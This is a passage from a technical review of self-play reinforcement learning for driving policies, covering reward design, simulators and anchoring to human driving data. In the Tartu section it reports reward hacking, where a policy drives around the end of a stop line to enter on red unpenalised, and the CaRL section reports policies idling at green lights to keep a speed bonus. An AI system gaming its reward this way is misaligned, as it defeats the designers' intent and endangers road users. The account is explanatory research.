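In Gigaflow, a pedestrian is essentially a very small car, as little as 80 centimetres in size, with the same steering, types of reward and network as a lorry. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed this using the TerraZero simulator. Its pedestrians can turn and stop like people on foot, start near crosswalks and road edges, and have rewards that encourage them to use pavements and wait at the kerb. Cyclists prefer the edge of the lane. A car that hits a pedestrian receives double the usual collision penalty.

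These changes introduce partners with different abilities and habits, but programmers chose those habits. A SHRED pedestrian waits at the kerb because its reward encourages this, and the cars learn to expect it. This practice is useful if the reward produces human-like behaviour, but otherwise training with more pedestrians only makes the cars better at dealing with unrealistic ones.

Each type of road user also has its own memory, unlike the agents in Gigaflow. A SHRED car can notice over several seconds that another driver keeps drifting or braking, and can allow for it. This should help with unfamiliar drivers, since a car still cannot see anyone else's reward weights. But memory also removes one obstacle to private codes, because two copies of the same policy could learn to read a sequence of movements, much like the blinker code in Vinitsky's example.

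Chang and colleagues found that training with all three types of road user produced much better planning than training with cars alone, especially in scenes with many interactions. SHRED also outscored every planner they compared it with on the 80 InterPlan scenes. On Waymo's test of realistic traffic, it scored 0.631, against 0.619 for Gigaflow and 0.604 for a version of SHRED whose road users all shared the same rewards and ways of moving. That last version also trained by self-play in the same simulator, so variety in the partners itself seems to matter. But SHRED changes the partners' bodies, rewards and networks together, so this comparison does not show which change helped most.

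### An open version of Gigaflow

For more than a year after the Gigaflow paper, no openly available system could match its results. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues present one in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. It comes from the car-parts supplier Valeo, the research organisation KE:SAI and Vinitsky's laboratory at New York University. They released the simulator, training code and trained policies. Like Gigaflow, OpenGigaflow trains only on CARLA maps, but it reproduces the training recipe on one graphics processor instead of eight.

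OpenGigaflow matches the benchmark performance of Gigaflow, TerraZero and *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026). DriveZero turns recordings of real traffic into interactive worlds for reinforcement learning. Its policy averaged 93.57 over six nuPlan tests, helped by a search over possible actions during driving. The four systems use different maps and partners but reach similar scores, which suggests that good benchmark driving does not depend on one particular mixture of partners. It may also mean that the benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the best policies.

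Speed may be the most useful difference for studying conventions. OpenGigaflow handles 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight newer processors, compared with 2.8 million for TerraZero on eight processors of a different type. At OpenGigaflow's rate, a trillion transitions would take about 26 hours. A university laboratory could train several policies from different random seeds and pair them at an unmarked crossing to see whether they agree on who goes first. None of the benchmark results for these four systems comes from such a cross-play test.

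## What the reward must say, and what goes wrong when it does not

Practice with unreliable drivers makes a policy careful, but it doesn't teach the policy which car people expect to go first. A designer can try to teach that through the reward. Good driving has many aspects, though, and training doesn't encourage any that the reward leaves out unless they earn reward indirectly.

### One point for arriving

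In their 2026 experiments, Cornelisse and colleagues used almost the simplest reward possible. A car gains 1 point for coming within two metres of its goal, loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and otherwise gets nothing. They warn that a policy trained this way may reverse all the way to its goal, slide there sideways or drive against oncoming traffic.

The reward permits reversing because the goal is only a position. If the goal is behind the car, backing up to it is faster than turning round and gets the same reward. The reward also permits driving in the oncoming lane, because a car leaves the road only when it crosses the road's edge. And since a collision requires two vehicles to touch, the penalty for passing a cyclist at ten centimetres is no greater than for passing at two metres.

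The simulator, not the reward, prevents sideways driving. Each action moves the car a chosen distance forwards and sideways and turns it by a chosen angle, so without limits a car could slide sideways or spin on the spot. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore cap acceleration at 8 metres per second squared and allow sideways movement only in proportion to forward movement. These limits rule out impossible manoeuvres but do not favour any style of driving.

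The resulting policy sometimes drove aggressively. In one scene it drove through a narrow gap, where a policy trained with some human data waited for the other cars to pass. Doing so may be fairly safe among copies, since the same network estimates the gap from both cars. But a human driver seeing a car come that close might brake or swerve, which would change the gap.

### Why the agents hurry

Cornelisse and colleagues point out that human drivers want to arrive on time. Their self-play policy tries to arrive as soon as possible because its discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second halves the value of reaching the goal with every 6.9 seconds of delay. A person would have the same incentive to hurry if their destination had a 1% chance of disappearing every tenth of a second.

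This rewards taking large risks to save a little time. Suppose a car can reach its goal in six seconds by staying behind a slow lorry, or in four by overtaking through the oncoming lane. The goal is worth 0.55 if the car waits and 0.67 if it overtakes. If a crash would happen two seconds from now and carries a penalty of 1 point, overtaking has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 8.2%, though no sensible driver would accept a risk near that level to save two seconds.

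Removing the discount would remove this reason to hurry. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that discounting is generally considered incorrect when defining a task with a definite end, such as a trip. Nearly all the driving studies they reviewed used it anyway, because it helps deep reinforcement learning. A designer can compromise by discounting more slowly. In Gigaflow, where the factor is 0.999 per 0.3 seconds, a goal takes about three and a half minutes to lose half its value. With the same 1-point crash penalty, overtaking the lorry would raise the expected return only if the chance of a crash were below 0.33%.

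### Gigaflow's nine terms

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call Gigaflow's reward "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and cite it as an example of laborious reward engineering. Each agent's weights come from the ranges in the table. The last column is an interpretation, and some terms serve more than one purpose.

| Term | What the agent gains or loses | Main purpose |
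|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 at each waypoint and at the destination, where it must also slow to below 3 m/s | The task itself |
| Collision | −0 to −3, plus −0.1 for each m/s of speed | Safety |
| Off-road | −0 to −3 | Safety |
| Comfort | Up to −0.1 each time acceleration, or its rate of change, exceeds a limit | Taste |
| Lane | A penalty for driving against the lane direction, and small bonuses for staying parallel to the lane and near a preferred position in it | Law and taste |
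| Velocity | +0.0025 per second for moving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s | Aid to learning |
| Reversing | −0.00025 to −0.0075 per second | Taste |
| Stop line | −0 to −1 for crossing it at a red light | Law |
| Time step | −0.000025 per second, except when standing still | Aid to learning |

Part of the collision penalty grows with speed, so even the most reckless agents have a reason to slow down before hitting something. An agent with a collision weight of zero still loses 1 point in a crash at 10 metres per second, as much as it gains for reaching a goal.

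The weights on the lane term can greatly change an agent's behaviour. With the highest weights, an agent driving against traffic at 10 metres per second loses about 0.28 points per second, so in four seconds it loses more than it gains by reaching a goal. With the lowest weights, it loses only 0.015 points per minute. Gigaflow's occasional wrong-way drivers are agents with weights near the lower end of this range.

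The velocity bonus sped up early training and helped the cars avoid gridlock. The time-step penalty works much like extra discounting, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues switch it off for stationary cars, which makes agents more likely to wait at lights and junctions.

An agent that discounts future rewards still loses value by waiting at a red light. Suppose that a goal worth 1 point lies just beyond the light. With Gigaflow's discount factor, waiting ten seconds reduces the goal's value by 3.3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by 18%. The stop-line weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if we ignore the risk of a crash, about one agent in 30 would gain by running a ten-second light, and nearly one in five would gain by running a one-minute light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training so that agents with a high stop-line weight would never have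 an incentive to run one. At the faster discount rate of 0.99 per tenth of a second, even a ten-second wait would reduce the goal's value by 63%.

The trained policy also waits at the much longer lights it sometimes meets in benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to its "reactive nature". It has no memory, so if nothing else in the scene has changed, a car that has waited for a minute gets the same observation as one that has waited for five seconds.

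The Gigaflow paper is less clear about the penalty for running stop signs. Its main text mentions a penalty for running "red lights or stop signs", but the detailed definition covers only red lights. The penalty probably did cover stop signs, because Gigaflow committed almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA, and Vinitsky, a co-author, says that stopping at a stop sign would not emerge from self-play.

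None of the nine terms concerns which car has priority, how much distance to keep, or whether to stop for someone waiting at a crosswalk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights after training until the policy drives as much like a recorded human as possible. This could make the policy match a human's smoothness or position in the lane. But no weight would switch it from one priority rule to another, because no term in the reward distinguishes the two.

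### What the Tartu policy ignored and what it got around

For Tartu, Sisask and colleagues adapted the reward from Gigaflow. Each waypoint is worth 0.25 points. The collision penalty is a weight between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, so an agent with a weight of zero loses no points in a crash at any speed. A collision ends an agent's run only if the agent's weight is at least 0.5, so the more careless agents can crash and keep earning points.

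Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle driven by one of these careless agents, with a collision weight below 0.1. If the weights had no effect, the figure would be only about 19%. Pairs in which both vehicles had weights this low were even more overrepresented. They made up 1% of pairs but were involved in 8% of collisions. But if one vehicle had a low weight, the other vehicle's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone.

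In the staged encounters at stop lines, every car had the highest weights used in training, so a difference in caution cannot explain why the main-road car usually gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed only one outcome, and the change was odd, because the side-road car had gone first with the line visible but gave way once it was hidden.

The crosswalk tests show that a collision penalty can teach a policy to avoid pedestrians in its path, but not necessarily to give way to those waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the policy usually gave way, but it stopped before the crosswalk in only 14% of scenes and passed behind the pedestrian in 71%. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never reacted to cars, so a car had to stop or steer around them to avoid a collision. The policy gave way much less often to pedestrians still waiting at the side of the road,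 who were not in the car's way.

The reward included a penalty for running red lights, but the policy sometimes avoided it by driving around the stop line. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA. About 84% occurred because CARLA and the Tartu reward define a violation differently. In these cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The Tartu reward allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation unless the car is fully inside the intersection. In the other 16%, the policy moved into the oncoming lane, drove past the end of the stop line and entered the intersection on red. The line on the map spans only the lane that enters the intersection, so the car never touched it and received no penalty.

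Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red, which would fix this. But they don't know why Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with what they believe was nearly the same reward.

They deliberately left out a penalty for failing to stop at stop signs. Their map represents stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. A penalty would have taught the policy to stop at every such line, even on an empty road. Without one, nothing in the reward favored stopping unless another car was in the way, which explains most of the stop-sign violations described earlier.

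### Agreement is not the human rule

Pal and colleagues had hoped that road rules would emerge as the best way to keep traffic moving, so designers would not need to write them into self-driving software. In their experiments, the cars did develop several social driving behaviours, especially when perception was noisy and traffic was dense. The Tartu policy also learned to settle who goes first. However, a collision penalty only encourages the cars to agree on a rule, and the reward is the same whichever rule they agree on.

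The earlier crossing example shows why a larger crash penalty doesn't help. Going first earned 1 point, waiting for the other car earned 0.9, a standstill earned nothing and a crash lost 10. Suppose one car is on a main road and the other is on a side road. If the crash penalty rises from 10 to 1,000, "the main-road car goes first" and "the side-road car goes first" are both still equilibria. Nobody crashes under either rule, so each still earns an average of 0.95 for a driver who is on each road half the time.

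To favour the human rule, the reward has to treat the two cars differently. Suppose the reward subtracts a penalty of y from the side-road car whenever it goes ahead of the main-road car. If the cars have settled on the wrong rule, the side-road car gets 1 − y by going. If it waited instead, both cars would stand still and it would get 0. The wrong rule therefore remains an equilibrium until the penalty exceeds 1, the side-road car's full reward for going before the penalty.

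A smaller fine can still influence which rule emerges. If both cars go half the time at the start of training, a fine of 0.2 reduces the side-road car's average reward for going by 0.1. Its probability of going then falls slightly faster than the main-road car's, which makes the human rule more likely to emerge. But noise in the first few batches could outweigh this small effect, and once the wrong rule is established, the fine is too small to reverse it.

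### The case for more terms

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo et al., 2026) uses a reward of this unequal kind. Its method, PHASE, trains cars and articulated lorries on highways by self-play. When two vehicles collide, only a vehicle at fault loses points. If one vehicle is clearly behind the other, it is at fault. If neither is clearly behind, both are at fault. This gives a following driver a strong reason to keep a distance, roughly as human rules about rear-end collisions do.

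A policy could also exploit the rule, because a car that cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind is not penalized. Qiu and colleagues do not report that their policy did this, and they found the rule important for stable training. But a policy that learned to cut in this way would be dangerous around human drivers, who can't always brake in time.

PHASE's reward has eight terms, covering the goal, lane boundaries, collisions, the road's edge, alignment with the lane, a target speed, progress towards the goal, and runs that end early because the goal is already behind the car. Early in training, the progress bonus helps the policy learn to reach the goal, but it shrinks to zero by the end. Meanwhile, the collision penalty grows to 2.69 times its initial size.

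The researchers trained PHASE on synthetic traffic on 22 American highway maps and tested it in 512 scenes from exiD, a dataset of German highway traffic. They compared it with the simpler self-play method that Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues published in 2025, trained on the same synthetic traffic. The success rate is the share of vehicles that reached their goal without causing a collision with another vehicle:

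| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PHASE | 96.3% |
| PHASE with ordinary PPO | 91.9% |
| PHASE without equal weighting of sparse and dense traffic | 87.3% |
| PHASE without the gradual changes to rewards and traffic | 83.9% |
| Simpler method with PHASE's network | 43.7% |
| Simpler method | 26.6% |

The large gap between PHASE and the simpler method supports adding reward terms, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because PHASE also differs in its network, learning algorithm, information about each vehicle and treatment of failed runs. None of the comparisons removes only the extra reward terms. The simpler method was also designed for city streets, so its poor result on highways is not surprising. The policy under test drove the other vehicles too, so the success rate doesn't show how well it would drive with people.

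Other recent systems also use rewards with many terms. *TerraTransfer* (2026), which combines self-play with a pretrained vision system, rewards goal-reaching, comfort, speed and compliance with traffic rules, among other things. In SHRED, Chang and colleagues penalize pedestrians for being on the road, but mildly enough that some still jaywalk. With a stronger penalty, fewer pedestrians would jaywalk, so the cars would be less prepared for real pedestrians.

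### The case against designing rewards by hand

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and developed eight sanity checks for reward functions. The publications predate most large-scale self-play for driving, but the checks apply to any reward. The first is for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good results instead of the results themselves. At least 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping. In one, for example, the reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

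Another check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Any reasonable person would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues had enough information to make this comparison for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. This can easily happen when a car earns points for progress. If it gains 1 point every ten metres and loses 50 for crashing, a car that crashes after one kilometre ends with 50 points, while a parked car has none.

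They then asked how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward. For all nine functions, that crash rate per kilometre was higher than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest function allowed 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate.

The bare reward of Cornelisse and colleagues passes the parked-car check but fails this stricter one. A successful trip earns 1 point and a crash loses 1, so without discounting, driving is better than parking if more than half of trips succeed. If each trip is 90 metres long and crashes happen halfway, driving breaks even at one crash every 135 metres. Gigaflow's careful drivers lose 4 points in a crash at 10 metres per second. For a trip with a single goal worth 1 point, they break even at one crash for every four successful trips, which would still be a disastrous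 crash rate on a real road.

Yet Gigaflow's policy drove more than three million kilometres between incidents in traffic made up of its copies. The check measures when staying parked earns more reward than driving, and a policy that can learn to avoid crashes will keep improving long after that point. A low crash penalty does more harm when the policy can save time by taking a risk, as with the slow lorry. Knox and colleagues accept that a large crash penalty at the start might teach a policy never to drive, so they suggest starting with a small one and increasing it as the policy improves, much as PHASE does.

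Their broadest criticism is of how designers choose the reward's terms. The eight research teams that described their process to them had all adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning algorithm or one set of test roads and fail elsewhere. Cornelisse and colleagues similarly call hand-designed rewards for self-play labour-intensive and brittle.

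However, a reward can also have too few terms. Another of the eight checks is for missing attributes, because a reward that omits something people care about gives it no value. A reward with no term for giving way fails this check, even if it measures arrivals and crashes well.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, offer a compromise. They train a single car among simulated traffic, without self-play. The car earns reward only for completing its route, which is worth 100 points in total. At each step, its reward is

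(progress along the route) × (penalty factors) − (terminal penalty).

Each penalty factor is 1 if the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't, so the car earns less for progress it makes while speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run and deducts 1 more point. A car that crashes after 10% of the route therefore forfeits 91 points, while one that crashes after 95% forfeits only 6.

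Jaeger and colleagues compared this with the reward of an earlier system, Roach, which adds separate bonuses for the right speed, position and direction. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car kept collecting the speed bonus. Some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red one. The simple reward avoids this loophole because a stationary car makes no progress.

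PPO did better with Roach's reward when batches were small and with the simple reward when they were large. With 256 samples per update, it reached a driving score of 34 out of 100 with Roach's reward and 21 with the simple one. With 1,024 samples, it scored 2 with Roach's reward and 38 with the simple one. Large batches make it practical to spread training over many simulators, and a policy trained on the simple reward with 300 million samples in total reached 64.

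This result favours rewarding outcomes over prescribing how to drive, but the simple reward still includes traffic law. A program can easily check whether a car is speeding or has run a red light. Checking whether it gave way properly is much harder, and Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general method for stop lines. A side-road car is allowed to go first if the main-road car is far enough away or is about to turn off. A designer could penalise the side-road car for making the main-road car brake hard, but in self-play the main-road cars may learn to slow down early, and then the penalty would never apply. For behaviour like this, the Tartu team suggests learning from human driving data instead.

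## Anchoring self-play to a little human driving data

Recordings of human driving contain many habits that are hard to put into a reward. A recording of a junction shows which car waited, even if nobody can write a general rule for giving way. But a policy that only copies recordings drives badly. The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what the recorded driver did next, and small errors in its predictions add up. Once the car is half a metre from where a person would have been, it is in a situation that the recordings hardly cover, so its next prediction will probably be worse. Several research teams have therefore combined cloning with self-play, using the recordings to determine which conventions the policy follows and self-play to make it drive well.

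### Two observations per car

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich of Facebook AI Research proposed an early version in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, the source of the grid game in which some groups of simulated cars learned to drive on the left and others on the right. They assume that a newcomer will join a group with an established convention and has a few observations of that group. Each observation pairs a state s with the action a that a member of the group took there. In observationally augmented self-play, the policy π maximises

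(reward in self-play) + λ · Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum covers all the observations and λ sets their weight. The logarithm is zero if the policy is certain to take the observed action, and very negative if it almost never would.

To explain why this should help, Lerer and Peysakhovich analyse a simpler learner. Two players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy until neither changes. The equilibrium they reach depends on the policy they start from. Lerer and Peysakhovich then consider replacing the starting policy's action with the group's action in every observed state before the players begin. They prove that every starting policy that led to the group's convention without this change still does, and that with the right observation, some others do too.

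The proof requires strategic complements, which means that the more closely one player keeps to a convention, the more closely the other's best response keeps to it too. The overwritten policy is at least as close to the convention as the original, so the best response to it is at least as close as before, and the same holds for every later response. If the original path ended at the convention, the new one does too. Some observation also adds a new start. If a policy outside the basin is changed to match the convention one state at a time, it eventually becomes the convention, so it must enter the basin at some step. A single observation therefore moves the policy just before that step into the basin.

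Driving on one side of the road meets the condition, since every extra driver who keeps left makes it more dangerous to keep right. Politeness may not meet it, because if a few drivers start leaving large gaps, others may benefit from cutting in.

In the theorem, the observations change only the starting point. Forcing players to match them throughout training could create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. Suppose five players each choose A or B and get a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Normally they end up all choosing A or all choosing B. If one of them must always choose A, the other four choosing B is also an equilibrium. Reducing λ to zero during training would avoid this, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

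In the traffic experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a newcomer with observations of one group and then placed it among nine cars from that group. With 20 observations, two for each of the ten cars, it earned nearly as much reward as a car that had trained with the group from the start. Cloning from the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver, because they were too few to teach driving. The newcomer needed them only to identify which of two conventions the group followed.

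Another experiment used a game in which the better convention is hard to find. Two players on a grid get 1 point for stepping on a plant, or 5 points each for stepping on a stag at the same moment. Hunting the stag is pointless while the other player is still bad at it, so ordinary self-play settled on gathering plants in every run. When self-play was augmented with a moderate number of observations of successful hunters, it often learned to hunt. A little data can therefore lead to a convention that self-play would almost never reach by itself. However, the existing groups in all these experiments were trained agents that, unlike human drivers, consistently followed a single convention.

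### How much a human habit is worth

Later methods replace the handful of observations with an anchor, a fixed policy fitted to human behaviour. A penalty then pulls the learning policy towards the anchor in every situation it meets. The penalty is usually a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)).

It is zero if p and q give every action the same probability.

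*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* applies such a penalty to the game that DORA had learned without human data. Let Q(a) be the expected score of action a and τ the anchor, a network that imitates human players. Each player looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ).

At the maximum, Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving a little probability from one action to another would help. Solving for π gives

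π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose the anchor gives a human action 90% probability and an alien one 10%, and λ is 0.1. If both actions are worth the same, the policy keeps the anchor's probabilities. If the alien action is worth 0.1 more, its odds rise by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, and the human action's probability falls to 77%. If the alien action is worth 0.5 more, the factor is about 148 and the human action's probability falls to 6%. The two actions are equally likely when the difference is about 0.22, and above that the policy favors the alien action despite the anchor.

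This limits what the anchor can do at the unmarked crossing. Suppose humans let the car from the right go first, so the anchor gives going a probability of 90% for a car from the right and 10% for a car from the left. If the copies have settled on the opposite rule, a car from the right that goes anyway gets −10, compared with 0.9 for waiting. With λ at 0.1, the anchor is far too weak to overcome this gap of 10.9.

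At the start of training, the same anchor can decide which rule the policy learns. In the earlier example, chance made the untrained policy go 51% of the time from the left and 49% from the right. Going then earned 4.8 less than waiting for a car from the left and 5.1 less for a car from the right, so training led to the wrong rule. The anchor shifts this comparison by about 0.22 against going from the left and 0.22 in favour of going from the right. This swaps the two figures, so training moves towards the human rule instead. In this simple model, chance would have to give the wrong rule a lead of about four percentage points for training to end there. The wrong rule is still an equilibrium, but fewer training runs will reach it.

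### Diplomacy with six people

Earlier tests of DORA in seven-player Diplomacy had involved only other programs. The team behind *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* held a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six human players and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. Four programs played 50 games each:

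| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

With standard errors of three to four percentage points, the results do not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

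Starting from human play and then training without a penalty worked less well. A program called DNVI did this, and it predicted human moves less accurately as training went on. It scored 15% in a mixed population of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. The theorem about basins of attraction assumes that a good starting point is enough, but in a game as complicated as Diplomacy it evidently wasn't. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies a similar method to Hanabi, also keeps the same cloned anchor throughout training to stop the policy from drifting away from human conventions.

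Diplodocus plays less like a human than it expects other players to. It predicts their moves using λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but uses 0.0001 for its own moves after the first turn. At that weight, it prefers any alternative that gains more than about 0.0002 of the total score over a move humans choose 90% of the time. Diplodocus therefore plays something close to a best response to human-like opponents who also care about winning. BRBot instead plays a best response to a pure imitation model, which makes blunders that real people would avoid.

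### Which way round the penalty runs

Most of the driving studies use KL(τ‖π), with the anchor first, while the Diplomacy method uses KL(π‖τ). The order matters because KL divergence averages over the actions of whichever policy comes first. KL(π‖τ) therefore penalizes the trained policy for doing things that humans rarely do, while KL(τ‖π) penalizes it for rarely doing things that humans often do.

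The best policy also has a different form. For a single decision with fixed values, it becomes

π(a) = λ · τ(a)/(μ − Q(a)),

where the constant μ is larger than every Q(a) and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the same 90% anchor and λ at 0.1, the human action keeps these probabilities:

| Extra reward for the alien action | Policy first (Diplomacy) | Anchor first (most driving studies) |
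|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | Practically 0% | 1.8% |

With the anchor first, the probability of the human action falls sooner but never quite reaches zero. The difference is greater for actions that are missing from the data. Suppose the anchor gives an emergency swerve a probability of one in a million because nobody swerved in the recordings. With the policy first, swerving has to be worth 1.4 points more than the usual action before the policy does it half the time. With the anchor first, 0.2 points is enough. When the penalty for a crash is 1 point and the anchor was trained on only half an hour of calm driving, the driving researchers' choice to put the anchor first seems safer.

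Wang and colleagues justify their choice by saying that it heavily penalizes the policy for abandoning actions that are likely under the anchor, but still lets it adapt where a new city requires it. In practice, PPO only roughly approximates these solutions and often rescales the rewards, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular car will behave.

### The first anchored drivers

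Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, anchored self-play to 30 minutes of human driving. They first trained a policy to imitate the drivers of Waymo's recording vehicles in 200 street scenes. They then trained a second policy by self-play in the same scenes, with a small penalty for diverging from the first. They called the method human-regularized PPO (HR-PPO). Their simulator ran at about 2,000 steps per second, and training on 140 million transitions took five days.

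The study's headline collision rate of 3% is for copies driving together in the 200 training scenes. In 10,000 new scenes, with one car among replayed humans, the results were much worse:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human drivers | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The anchor nearly halved the collision rate of self-play. The anchored policy collided about as often as the clone, but it left the road about half as often (9.3% against 19.1%) and reached its goal far more often. The anchor helped most where cars had to interact. In the training scenes, 40% to 65% of unanchored cars collided with replayed traffic when their path crossed at least one other car's. For anchored cars, the collision rate in replayed traffic was only five to eight percentage points higher than among copies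 of themselves.

The policy also did not copy some of the clone's mistakes. The recordings are noisy, and cars that repeated the recorded actions left the road more than 12% of the time. The anchored policy left the road in 2% to 4% of cases when driving among copies of itself in the training scenes. A car that left the road could no longer earn the goal reward, and the anchor was too weak to outweigh that loss.

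In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger anchor, a traffic model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the policy takes only its own surroundings and has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the anchor. They put the policy first in the KL penalty and trained for a billion steps. Their main measure was Waymo's realism score, which compares features such as speed, distance to other cars and lane-keeping with recorded driving. Plain self-play scored 0.710, HR-PPO 0.716 and SPACER 0.741. The anchor itself scored 0.766 but took about ten times as long to simulate the same scenes.

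A weaker anchor was nearly as useful. When the researchers replaced the original anchor with a model a tenth of its size that scored only about 0.64, the policy trained with it still scored 0.73. They conclude that the policy uses the anchor as a guide and doesn't simply copy it. If so, an anchor fitted to very little data might also be good enough.

Their method also allowed a direct reward for actions that are likely under the anchor, but this helped much less than the KL penalty because it doesn't reward variety. With the policy first, the negative of the KL divergence is the expected value of log τ(a) plus the entropy of π, a measure of how varied its actions are. The likelihood reward contains only the first term. If 60% of people go at a junction and 40% wait, a policy maximises that reward by always going. With the KL penalty, it does best by going 60% of the time, unless the other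 rewards favour one action. In the experiments, the likelihood reward alone made the policy less varied. Adding it to the task reward changed realism from 0.70 to 0.69, while the KL penalty raised it to 0.73.

In the main experiment, all pedestrians and cyclists followed paths recorded from real people, so the anchor was not the only source of human behaviour in training.

### Thirty minutes of driving, 63 years of practice

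In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving data an anchor needs, which the two studies above do not show. They used a simulator almost 200 times as fast as the 2024 one and fitted anchors to between ten minutes and 30 hours of driving. Self-play controlled every road user during training, so that the anchor would be the only source of human behaviour.

The first of two training stages produces the anchor. It uses 30 minutes of driving from 200 Waymo scenes, as in the 2024 study. The researchers used only the track of the recording car, which an expert was driving by hand, because the tracks of the surrounding cars are noisier. They worked out which simulator action would move the car from each recorded position to the next, and placed the simulated car at each position to record what it would observe there. They then trained a network to predict the action from the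 observation, and froze it.

In the second stage, a new policy with memory starts from random weights and trains by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. PPO maximizes the bare reward described earlier while keeping λ · KL(τ‖π) small in the situations that the policy meets, with λ = 0.075. Any human-like behavior must therefore come from the anchor or the scenes.

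The 30-minute anchor is a poor driver. When it controls every car, only 28% of cars reach their goal without a collision or leaving the road. The policy trained with it succeeds 97% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues compared the anchored policies with unanchored self-play and with SMART, a model that learns by imitation, in 10,000 unseen scenes:

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replayed humans | Off-road among replayed humans |
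|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model that had imitated the full dataset. More data made no clear difference. This would make sense if the data mainly determines which convention the policies follow, since a few examples are enough to distinguish one habit from another, while driving skill takes far more practice. The anchored policies also collided less often when driving with copies of themselves, so adapting to humans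 did not make them coordinate worse with each other.

The gain in overall safety was smaller, because the anchored policies left the road about twice as often. The two error rates add up to 2.7% without an anchor, 2.8% with ten minutes of data, 2.1% with 30 minutes and 1.8% with three hours, so the ten-minute anchor brought no overall improvement. Some of the off-road errors may come from the data, because replaying the recorded actions in the simulator also takes the car off the road in about 1% of scenes.

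The thirty-minute figure also excludes another use of human recordings. During self-play, the cars' starting positions and goals came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which cover 125 hours of traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues treat this as easily obtained background information, since it contains no driving actions. But with the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% after training in ten scenes to 0.7% after training in 50,000.

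### Slower and gentler

The anchored policies took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for pure self-play. They also followed the recorded drivers more closely. Anchoring reduced the average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position along the route from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres.

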